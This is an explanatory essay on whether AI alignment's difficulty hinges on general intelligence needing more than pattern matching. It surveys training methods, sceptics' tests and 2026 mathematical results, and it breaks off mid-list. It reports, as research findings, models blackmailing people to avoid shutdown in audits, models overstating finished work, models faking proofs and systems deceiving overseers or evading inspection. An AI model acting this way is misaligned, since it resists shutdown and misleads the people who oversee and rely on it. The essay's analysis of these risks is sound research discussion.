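# Does the difficulty of AI alignment depend on whether general intelligence needs more than pattern matching?

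## The question and the terms it turns on

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and behavior match what its developers, or humanity, intend. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this will be for very capable AI, partly because they disagree about whether current training methods can produce general intelligence. Today's leading AI systems are built on language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further to be useful. Some researchers think such models can develop general intelligence with roughly the training they get now. Others think this kind of training will not produce it at any scale, and that someone must first invent a further capability, usually described as open-ended novel reasoning. This second position can be called the new-capability view.

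The two beliefs lead people to interpret the same chatbot differently. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026), who works on alignment at Anthropic, described how the company audits its Claude models. One AI agent tries to make the model misbehave by putting it in a tempting scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that it could prevent by harming people, and a second AI judges the transcript. By this measure, the Claude models of September and November 2025 behaved much better than those of May. Some extra training examples and prompts had nearly eliminated one alarming class of behaviour, which includes blackmailing people to avoid being switched off. Leike concluded that alignment increasingly looks solvable.

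Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on the safety of future AI at the Astera Institute, accepts that Claude is nice and, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), counts this as real evidence about current language models. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he treats it as no evidence either way about the superintelligence he worries about, because he expects that to run on a different kind of algorithm. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the podcast host Liron Shapira said he had become slightly more optimistic after a few weeks with Anthropic's coding agent, because it was so capable and still so obedient. Byrnes did not change his view and, when pressed for a number, put the chance of catastrophe at 90%.

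People who agree that current models seem fairly well aligned still disagree about how hard alignment is. Leike says that the field is still working in "easy mode", since people can read and understand what the models produce. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), finds most current models pretty well aligned but still thinks the problem is hard. The essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* is more confident, arguing that getting AI to try to do what people want is basically happening already. Others dispute that current models are well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) argues that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not.

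### How developers build a language model

Most leading labs keep their training methods secret, so the clearest accounts of how models are trained come from projects that publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents a Swiss family.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training reduces the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over all the text. The larger Olmo 3 model went through about 5.5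 trillion tokens this way, and then another 100 billion that its developers had chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The model learns what people tend to write in a given situation, and it writes that when someone runs it. This is imitation learning, which means predicting what a human would do and then doing it. No step in pretraining rewards the model for a good outcome.

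A model that has only been pretrained continues documents but does not reliably answer questions, so developers fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other AI models. Fine-tuning still trains the model to predict text, but on a much narrower selection of text.

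In preference training, a person or an AI model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the preferred one. In the original version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict people's choices, and its predictions serve as rewards. Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that trains the model directly on the pairs, and Olmo 3's developers used it with about 200,000 pairs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recounts that people were at first the only usable source of these judgements, and that cheaper AI-written data spread once models were good enough. Developers also write down the character they want a model to have. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes a long statement of intended values that it uses in training, and the Apertus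 team uses a published charter to guide its alignment stages.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass a test. The model writes many attempts, the program checks them, and training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that passed, without comparing them to anything a person wrote or liked. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy that went into Olmo 3, found that writing the attempts took far more time and power than updating the model. Olmo 3's developers also removed problems the model already solved too often, because there was nothing left to learn from them. Olmo 3's reasoning models get their preference training before this stage, while the Apertus models get it after.

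The difference between learning by imitation and learning from rewards for results matters a great deal later on, so we need a sense of how much each contributes. Of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their larger reasoning model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 and everything else about 9. But calendar time is a poor measure of how much ability each stage adds, and we can't infer much about the big labs from one open project. Byrnes illustrates the contributions with numbers he admits are somewhat made up. In his example, a model's chance of producing a certain hard proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference training and 30% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, and the later stages together multiply it by 300. Counted in factors of ten, about 95% of the improvement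 comes from imitation, which is why Byrnes thinks of language models as imitators first. Someone who wants the proof may well care more about the later stages, because they raise the chance of getting it from 0.1% to 30%.

### What people mean by "pattern matching"

Sceptics often say that language models only match patterns. "Pattern matching" can refer to at least three different abilities, and the argument changes depending on which one the speaker means.

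One is retrieval, in which the model repeats an answer from its training data. This causes problems in testing. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which test questions had leaked into a model's earlier training data. Rewards unrelated to correctness then raised the model's scores as effectively as rewards for correct answers did, so reinforcement learning had apparently taught it nothing about the subject.

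Another is recombination, where the model combines known pieces in an arrangement it has not seen. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines this exactly. Two fragments of input count as equivalent if swapping one for the other left the answer unchanged in at least k contexts the learner has seen. Suppose "Paris" and "the city with the Louvre" have led to the same answers in questions about mayors and about population. A learner that knows which river runs through Paris can then answer the same question about the city with the Louvre, even though it never saw that question. The coverage of a data set is everything the learner can reach from its examples by chains of such swaps. Pattern matching, on this definition, is generalisation inside the coverage.

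Chang and colleagues then trained small models on artificial tasks whose random rules left swapping as the main way to get a right answer. Accuracy inside the coverage rose with the number of shared contexts that supported a swap, but accuracy outside it stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. This is clear evidence about what swapping can do, but it does not show that large language models do nothing else, because the tasks were designed to remove other ways of finding the answer.

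Those other routes make up the third ability, which is applying a general rule to new cases. Chang and colleagues give two examples: using a property such as "the order of the inputs does not matter", and learning an operation at one step of a problem, then reusing it at a different step. A model that has learned how to carry digits, rather than just learning many sums, can add numbers that no chain of swaps would reach.

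Hardly anyone in the alignment dispute thinks language models are limited to retrieval. The best-known dismissal, "stochastic parrot", means roughly that they stitch together likely-sounding text without understanding it, which amounts to retrieval plus shallow recombination. Byrnes, who holds the new-capability view, rejects that description outright. In the discussion under his 2026 essay, he says that language models clearly capture deep and wide understanding while running. So he also grants that they use rules, at least in areas their training data covers, though he expects them to struggle more the further they get from it. He denies that they are capable of open-ended continual learning, in which new ideas keep building on earlier new ideas.

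Researchers on the other side think models do use general rules, and expect that with more reinforcement learning, better memory or both, a model that applies them well enough will discover new ones. One commenter argued more pointedly to Byrnes that because humans invent things, a really good imitator of humans would have to invent things too. If "pattern matching" means retrieval or recombination, nearly everybody agrees that general intelligence needs more, and nothing about alignment follows from that. The disagreement is over whether rule use, learned by today's methods, already contains what general intelligence needs or can develop into it.

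### General intelligence and misalignment

Both sides of this dispute mostly use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to figure out things one doesn't already know. Byrnes's standard example is humanity as a whole. People have much the same brains as they did in the Pleistocene, and nobody gave them training data from outside, yet they invented language, science and industry. An AI that could do the same kind of thing without human help would count as generally intelligent. Superintelligence is AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every domain.

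Other definitions of general intelligence lead to different conclusions about current AI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. It scored GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory as a glaring weakness. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, reports on four academics who argue that current AI already counts as AGI. Byrnes could accept every measurement behind both claims and keep his view, because a well-educated adult is mostly competent at things people already know how to do.

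"Misalignment" needs a similar distinction. The failings on Redwood Research's list are mundane misalignment, like the conduct of a careless contractor. An egregiously misaligned AI pursues its own aims without caring whether people live or die, and deceives them when that helps. A model can have many mundane failings without being egregiously misaligned. When people talk past each other about whether Claude is "aligned", it is often because they haven't said which kind of misalignment they mean.

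### What "difficulty" measures

People who call alignment hard may mean that existing techniques will not be enough, that the field lacks a theory it needs, or that developers will get few attempts. The essay *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) divides difficulty into ten levels, based on the least demanding approach that would work.

| Level | What would be enough | What makes it necessary |
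|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training with sensible goals | Only misuse and reckless goals pose serious risks |
| 2 | Diligent training on human feedback | Crude instructions miss edge cases |
| 3 | Added AI feedback that simulates human judgement | Human feedback alone is too sparse and unclear |
| 4 | AI help for people who judge work beyond their own ability | Models learn to tell overseers what they want to hear |
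| 5 | AI systems that also research better oversight | Human researchers need help to improve oversight |
| 6 | Tools that inspect a model's internal workings | Even perfect feedback on behaviour leaves deception in place |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems | Models learn to evade the inspection tools |
| 8 | Theory in advance of the system | Abilities jump too suddenly for safe experiments |
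| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | No deep-learning system can be aligned |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Two boundaries matter more than the exact numbers. Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system that understands its situation may have learned to produce whatever its overseers approve of. Above level 7, lessons from weaker systems no longer apply to stronger ones, and developers face a "first critical try", where a failure may be irreversible and so they can't debug by trial and error. The scale links the need for theory to the shortage of attempts. The need could exist without the shortage if a new kind of AI required new theory but arrived slowly, in weak early versions that people could study.

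Difficulty in this sense also depends on the kind of AI. According to the essay, AI feedback might be enough to align a language model but fail to align an equally capable agent built by reinforcement learning. How hard someone expects alignment to be therefore depends on which kind of AI they think will reach general intelligence.

Chris Olah of Anthropic has proposed a looser scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the unsolved mathematical problem P versus NP to impossible. *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) tries to express this scale in person-years, using very rough estimates made with help from AI models: 15,000 to 30,000 for making steam engines safe, about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo, and 3,600 to 27,000 for AI safety so far. It places alignment, as a guess, between steam and Apollo. P versus NP ranks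 above Apollo on Olah's scale, but its estimate is far lower, at 6,000 to 60,000 person-years. The upper part of the scale therefore measures how badly a problem needs an idea that nobody has had yet, rather than how much labour it needs. Money is much less reliable at producing such ideas than at adding labour.

Leike's plan is to build an AI that researchers can trust to do alignment research and let it help with the harder cases, which is close to level 5. Byrnes thinks aligning the AI he expects will take theory that does not yet exist, which puts him nearer level 8, though he considers the problem more tractable than the most pessimistic researchers do. Getting from the new-capability view to his estimate requires four claims: that today's training cannot produce open-ended discovery; that an AI capable of it would get its competence from pursuing outcomes instead of imitating people;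 that such an AI would be ruthless unless someone solves a new technical problem; and that the good conduct of current models is therefore weak evidence about it. Leike, for his part, has to defend the assumption that good conduct will last as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. If a capability is missing, people have until it is invented to prepare.

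## What the missing capability is said to be

People who hold the new-capability view agree that language models lack something, but they disagree about what it is. Their tests for it range from making a single important discovery to doing thousands of years of science unaided, so the same AI result can refute one sceptic's claim without refuting another's.

### An important discovery

Cole Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, proposed the easiest of these tests to pass. In *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025), he wrote that language models had never done anything important. They had proved no theorem anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science, although they had memorised more than any human could. He concluded that intelligence consists of several distinct functions, some of which the models lacked. He suspected that they could not learn efficiently within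 a conversation or lastingly between conversations, and that both failings had to do with restructuring what they had already learned.

A reader objected that almost all humans would fail this test too. Wyeth replied that failure is more surprising in a system that knows far more than any person, and that models also couldn't complete projects that take a mediocre employee a week or a month. The reader then asked what Wyeth would think if a model became the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. Wyeth said this would completely change his mind, provided the results were true and at least somewhat novel.

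In the discussion of *Have LLMs Generated Novel Insights?* (2025), by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, Wyeth described his standard as the production of conceptual knowledge, but he was also ready to count a proof of any open conjecture, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for the purpose. AI has since met the proof criterion by proving famous conjectures, but a proof that uses only familiar ideas may add little conceptual knowledge. The test in RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) is closer to the conceptual knowledge criterion. It requires an idea that, once explained in words, makes a person say "I get it now" and lets them build on it, as Darwin's theory of natural selection did.

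Wyeth explained the gap by arguing that models can't deliberate over many words, because training rewards them only for predicting the next one. A reader soon pointed out that the model's internal calculations at one word remain available at every later word, so training also rewards calculations that become useful only much later. Wyeth agreed that this removed an important part of his argument. A second reader then noted that a model's calculations must still pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. A chain of reasoning therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, however long the text, unless the model writes its thoughts down and reads them back.

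Today's reasoning models write out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning trains them to do it usefully. Wyeth doubted that such training would work well outside a narrow class of tasks. His doubt was about the training methods, not about a limit built into the models, and he has since said that he underestimated how capable reasoning models would become.

### New concepts

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on the theory of alignment, describes general intelligence by how humanity came to have such large effects on the world. People figured out how to figure things out, used those methods to learn a great deal, and then used what they had learned to build powerful things. On this account, improving the methods of discovery matters more than any particular discovery.

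Benson-Tilsen thinks language models fall short because their concepts are partial and don't grow or change to fit new situations, although a model can combine them in new ways and draw conclusions from them. Mathematicians, by contrast, extended the idea of a number from counting numbers to fractions, negative numbers and imaginary numbers, and had to rework what "number" meant each time. He also warns against judging models by what they can say. When a person talks sensibly about an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can assume that the person has a feel for the objects involved and would recognise them in an unfamiliar setting. He thinks this inference fails for language models because their training favours short tasks that are easy to score and come with plenty of examples.

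Benson-Tilsen calls an idea "originary" if whoever has it came up with it instead of copying it. As he explains in his debate with Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an originary idea need not be new to the world. A child works out the concept of a chair largely alone, even though other people already have it, and only later attaches the word to it. So a test can't just look for new output. Benson-Tilsen points out that a short script could print thousands of new mathematical definitions, some of which would probably be useful. He would be much more impressed by a model that produced concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needed them.

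He once suggested a more controlled experiment. Developers would remove every mention of angular momentum, the measure of rotational motion, from a model's training data, and then test whether the model could learn to reason about it from a few examples. He later decided that he had specified this badly, because it was unclear whether the developers should also remove the cross product. Textbooks now use this operation to define angular momentum, but physicists worked out angular momentum long before mathematicians developed the cross product. A model trained on the cross product would already have much of what it needed to reach the concept. Most important concepts have a similarly long history, spread over many other ideas, which makes it hard to say exactly when someone has invented one.

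### Learning from little

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency in acquiring new skills, meaning how much skill at unfamiliar tasks a system gains for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. On this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can increase it by adding training data. Each of the original ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet has said that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

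Demski accepts that language models need far more data than people do, but he doesn't think this is fundamental. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a human learns from. With some changes to the design and repeated passes over the same text, these models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Larger models also tend to learn more from the same data. This is good evidence that models can learn a language from much less data than the big labs' models use, but weaker evidence that they can learn an unfamiliar concept from a few examples, which is what Chollet and Benson-Tilsen both care about.

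### Discoveries that build on each other

Byrnes thinks the important thing is whether an AI can keep making discoveries. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he compares science with evolution, which generates variations, selects the ones that work, and builds new variations on those, without end. Science does the same with ideas. Byrnes argues that an AI that can do all three could go arbitrarily far beyond existing human knowledge, while an AI that only generates ideas needs people to select the good ones and build on them.

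Selection is easy when something can check the answers. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, had a simulator that could detect checkmate and so determine which side had won. Proof checkers do the same for formal mathematics, but humans built mathematics without them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Byrnes attributes this to discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and coherent, which improves with practice even when nobody supplies the right answers.

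Discernment matters most in areas such as law, military strategy and running a business, where no program can check the answer. Byrnes anticipates the reply that people have also made the least progress in these areas, so perhaps discernment doesn't achieve much without outside evidence. He sees some truth in this, but he thinks people need discernment to work out which evidence to collect and what it means. In his view, this explains why some scientists get so much further than others with the same number of measurements.

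In January 2025, Byrnes said that chatbots lacked the ability to accumulate corrections, though he did not say that they lacked discernment. They give decent answers when someone asks whether an idea is plausible, and reasoning models detect their own mistakes. But a model keeps a correction only until the conversation ends, unless its developers train it again. A scientist who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and the next textbook leaves it out, so the next generation starts with better knowledge.

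At the time, Byrnes allowed that language models might have all three abilities within a year. Later in 2025, he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that he believed they would never scale to superintelligence, whatever training or tools developers added. He admitted he could be wrong and chose not to argue for the claim there. One can accept his description of the missing capability without accepting that language models can never acquire it.

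### The sealed box

Byrnes illustrated the requirement with a thought experiment in the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Millions of language models run in a sealed box containing a simulated world, for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no outside help. Byrnes thinks it is impossible for language models as we know them to build new sciences and technologies in that box, as humans did between 30,000 BC and today.

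The models would have to store their discoveries somewhere, such as in the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Byrnes expects the models to fail even if the window could hold textbooks on every science invented since the box was closed, because they struggle with large amounts of interrelated material when nothing like it is in their weights. After a few centuries in the box, whole fields would depend on other fields that existed only in the window.

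One commenter suggested that competent adults who could remember only the past hour might still invent almost anything, if they took notes obsessively and kept finding better ways to use them. Byrnes answered with the example of linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. He imagined people from a century before it existed, each working on it for one hour and passing notes to a successor. A newcomer needs much longer than an hour to get comfortable with its many interdependent concepts, such as rank, determinants and eigenvectors. So, he argued, nobody would ever get far enough to add anything, however many people took part and however good the notes were.

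This seems right about people. Whether it carries over to language models depends on how similar a model with a long context is to a newcomer with an hour. A model can process a textbook in moments, and its training already covers a great many neighbouring concepts, which may be enough for it to learn the next one. A better version of Benson-Tilsen's experiment could test this. If a model could do original work in a subject it had encountered only in a textbook in its context window, Byrnes's argument would be much weaker, at least for the first new field or two.

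The other option is to train the models on their own discoveries, so that the new knowledge goes into their weights. This requires a way to decide which ideas are worth keeping. If the only filter is the models' own judgment, Byrnes expects errors to compound until the whole system fails. He also makes the separate and more contested claim that only consequentialist selection would work.

Byrnes thinks a language model can't learn the way people do just by imitating them. His example is Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Byrnes thinks a model can imitate Joe before the month and Joe after it, but can't imitate the change between them in a way that would carry over to other subjects. He thinks it would learn category theory and the usual misconceptions about it from the diaries of a thousand such students, but still couldn't invent a field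 that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether intelligence has a simple core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that open-ended discovery comes from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to language.

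For readers who doubt this about the cortex, he makes a similar argument about the whole brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet this one design was enough for everything people have invented since the Pleistocene. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and nobody has turned any of them into a simulation that can do what the cortex does. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out.

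That last conclusion is hard to dispute, but it doesn't follow that language models can't reach the same capability. The code that trains a language model is also short, and more than one simple algorithm might be capable of open-ended discovery. Others who hold the new-capability view doubt that the core is simple. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a very long and rich search, and that humans have found only a few of them. If he is right, the capability is more likely to arrive in pieces than all at once.

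Byrnes responds to the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom turn up long after they became possible, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which was still unsolved when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize. He saw no reason to assume that its proof had to be complicated just because nobody had found it. He considers the cortex itself his strongest answer, because it shows that an important algorithm remains undiscovered.

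### The case that language models already have the ingredients

Demski thinks models can learn more from predicting text than the sceptics believe. To predict text well, a model has to infer what the world is like from scattered clues, and Demski argues that what it infers can include insights that no text states. He points to an experiment in which researchers trained a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. Models trained only on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes write the code for it.

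These models inferred something that their new training data did not state. But Demski himself calls the set-up artificial, since people already knew the answers. The results also fall short of what Benson-Tilsen asks for, because the model already had the concept of Paris and only had to infer that Paris fitted the distances.

In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski considers how far this kind of inference could go. He uses the term "deductive closure" for everything that follows from some combination of what humans already know. A model that could also infer general patterns from the data and reason from them might reach a larger "inductive closure". No person can combine all of human knowledge, so either closure would contain much that nobody has noticed.

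The models Demski had tried fell far short of this. They explained textbook category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked about something slightly different, and their proofs of new theorems tended to assume the conclusion. He suspected that the second problem, and perhaps the first, was one of alignment, because training had taught the models to give people what they asked for. They therefore produced a convincing argument when they should have admitted that they were stuck. If he was right, training them to be more honest would also make them better at mathematics.

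A commenter on Demski's question doubted that human insight is as special as the sceptics suppose. A mathematician who wants to generalise a result may think of five rough ideas, reject four, pursue the last until it fails, and notice a neat trick along the way. Much of this looks like generating candidates and filtering them. The commenter described a mathematics paper for which a language model had suggested a conjecture and found an elegant proof, while the humans threw out its many wrong proofs. Giving the humans all the credit seemed odd to the commenter, who predicted that people who do so until AI can handle the whole process alone will think it has suddenly become creative, when it had been doing a growing share of the work for some time. Byrnes could accept most of this, since generation and selection are two of his three ingredients, but he would still want to know whether the filtering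 works without the humans.

Some people at the AI companies treat lasting memory as an ordinary engineering problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that current AI already has superhuman memory in its weights and its context window, and lacks only a way to move knowledge from the window to the weights. But the problem was still open in July 2026. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena et al., 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context, an approach Byrnes thinks can't work.

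Benson-Tilsen has heard many people say that AI needs just one more thing, such as memory, self-play or continual learning. He replies that engineers can't assume a bridge will stand just because they can't see why it would fall. He also thinks that the first working version of an idea is usually weak. AlphaZero's games against itself, for example, are a very limited version of the competition through which evolution produced human intelligence. Demski answers that if one addition isn't enough, researchers can try another, and AI may soon be able to help them look. This is a reason to expect that they will succeed eventually, but it gives little indication of how many attempts they will need.

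In the discussion under *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes says that if someone built a language model that kept learning by updating its own weights, the learning would come from the code that runs the updates and not from imitating people. He and the engineers might therefore agree that such a system works but disagree about whether it is a different kind of learning or a language model with better memory. For alignment, what those updates reward matters more than whether the result still counts as a language model.

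### What one result can refute

One success is enough to pass Wyeth's test. Benson-Tilsen looks for a steady supply of good concepts, which a single breakthrough can't demonstrate. On Chollet's definition, even a spectacular result is weak evidence of intelligence if it took an enormous amount of training data. Byrnes looks for a process that continues without people. An AI that proves a famous conjecture has not demonstrated such a process if humans chose the conjecture, a proof checker judged the attempts, and developers will decide whether the next model learns from the result.

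The recent proofs can therefore refute Wyeth's 2025 claim without refuting Byrnes's. Byrnes published his three ingredients about two weeks before Wyeth published his test, so the sceptics did not bring them in afterwards to replace it. The weakness of the sealed-box test is that nobody can run it for thousands of years, and an AI that passed it would already be the kind Byrnes is worried about.

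Byrnes also proposes a more practical test, whether an AI can found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. His example of the locked-up mathematicians suggests a test that would be easier to run. Researchers could leave a group of models alone for a month and check whether the results from the last week depend on concepts that the models invented in the first week. If they did, that would not prove that the models could keep going for centuries, but it would be direct evidence of the accumulation that Byrnes thinks they are incapable of.

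## Whether current AI reasons beyond its training data

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised almost everything people know but, as far as he knew, had never discovered anything. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, quotes him as one of many people commenting on this at the time. Wyeth had made the same complaint earlier that year. Nineteen months after Patel's remark, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

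The counterexamples people could offer in early 2025 were weak. One, from the discussion Demski started, was a rumour about a chemist stuck on a step in a synthesis. A language model supposedly suggested a change that worked, and the chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online. Another was an AI "co-scientist" that gave a research team five hypotheses, including one the team had already confirmed but not published. A reader later found that the team had published a related result and given it to the system.

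The best example was FunSearch, a DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs as part of an evolutionary search. A few of these programs produced a cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) with 512 points in eight dimensions. People were already interested in that problem, but a sceptic objected that DeepMind couldn't get more theorems just by leaving the system running.

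In cases like these, the people involved may have given the model most of the answer, or picked one good suggestion out of many bad ones. An experiment can rule out the first possibility by controlling what the model sees. A solution to a previously unsolved problem, with a proof that anyone can check, is strong evidence against both.

### Tests on unfamiliar material

The *Connecting the Dots* experiments, which Demski cited, control the information in this way. The model worked out from distances alone that the unnamed city was Paris. No single training example identified the city, because one distance fits a whole circle of places on the map. The model needed no worked examples in the prompt and did not write out its reasoning, so it must have combined the distances internally.

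The models that were given only a function's inputs and outputs could also work backward from an output to its input. This is more than retrieval, and looks more like using a rule than swapping familiar fragments. But the experiments don't test whether a model can form a concept it lacks.

ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, comes closer to testing how well a system learns something unfamiliar. It launched in March 2026 and puts the player in small interactive environments without stating the rules or the goal, which the player has to work out by trying actions. The designers recorded how many actions people needed on each level, so they can compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

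According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, at a cost of $26,000. It used the standard harness, software that connects a model to the puzzles and lets it keep notes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter OpenAI had built for it. ARC Prize's testers found that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and took an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did.

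The scores have since risen further. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter. In the yearly competition, whose results came out on 4 December, the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. The best entry on the older ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. All the winning programs can run offline.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing models because every model gets the same software. The adapter score is a better guide to what a company can achieve when it tries. The 37-point difference came from the software around the model, so some of the credit belongs to the engineers who wrote it. ARC Prize also says that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, since the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect. Counting actions measures how quickly a system learns inside a game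 but not the enormous amount of training it had beforehand, and Chollet's definition of intelligence includes both.

### The run of results in 2026

Mathematics offers clearer evidence of discovery, because researchers recorded many of its open problems long before language models existed. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for about 80 years. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had settled even a somewhat famous problem.

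Later results concerned better-known problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture stated that a simple test on a polynomial map guarantees that another polynomial map can undo it. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, in which a fluid that starts calm reaches infinite speed without any outside force. OpenAI also released 706 significant results at once in October, a release mathematicians now call "The Drop".

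Wyeth's 2025 claim that language models had proved no theorem anyone cared about was therefore out of date well before November. In March, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He later speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

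### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer at a known average rate as numbers get larger. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the actual count can stray from that average. For primes up to x, the error can't grow much faster than the square root of x. Riemann expressed this through the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. Certain points where the function equals zero determine the size of the errors, and Riemann proposed that these points all lie on one vertical line, where the real part is ½. A zero to the right of the line would make the errors larger.

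Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had already told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. According to Anthropic, Claude couldn't prove the hypothesis but found a different new result while trying. It recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and Alpöge and a colleague then did.

In the autumn Alpöge chose the approach himself. He started from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov that proves a simpler version of the hypothesis, about the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Roughly, Stepanov builds a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N solutions, then mN ≤ d, so there are at most d/m solutions, and for a given d this limit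 is tighter when m is larger.

This is hard to copy for ordinary primes, because mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge had found a way to combine two quite different ideas in a toy version of the problem, and steered the work towards a similar situation for the primes. This led the pair to consider chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift corresponds to one repeat in Stepanov's argument. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X.

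Alpöge wrote that this was one of tens of such moments, and that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge admitted not yet being an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that a summary of them "might make zero sense". Alpöge still contributed a lot, having prepared for this problem since student days, recognised which toy problem mattered and known what solving it would suggest. We can't tell from this how far Claude would have got without that guidance. The earlier failure with a generic prompt suggests that the guidance helped, but the two attempts differed in other ways too.

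*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the finished argument into three stages:

1. The first stage considers sums over the primes with their expected size subtracted. It shows that a suitable combination of these sums stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. This holds for every x between Y and Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as one likes.
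2. The second stage shows that a zero to the right of the line would leave a trace in the sums that is incompatible with this limit, so there are no such zeros.
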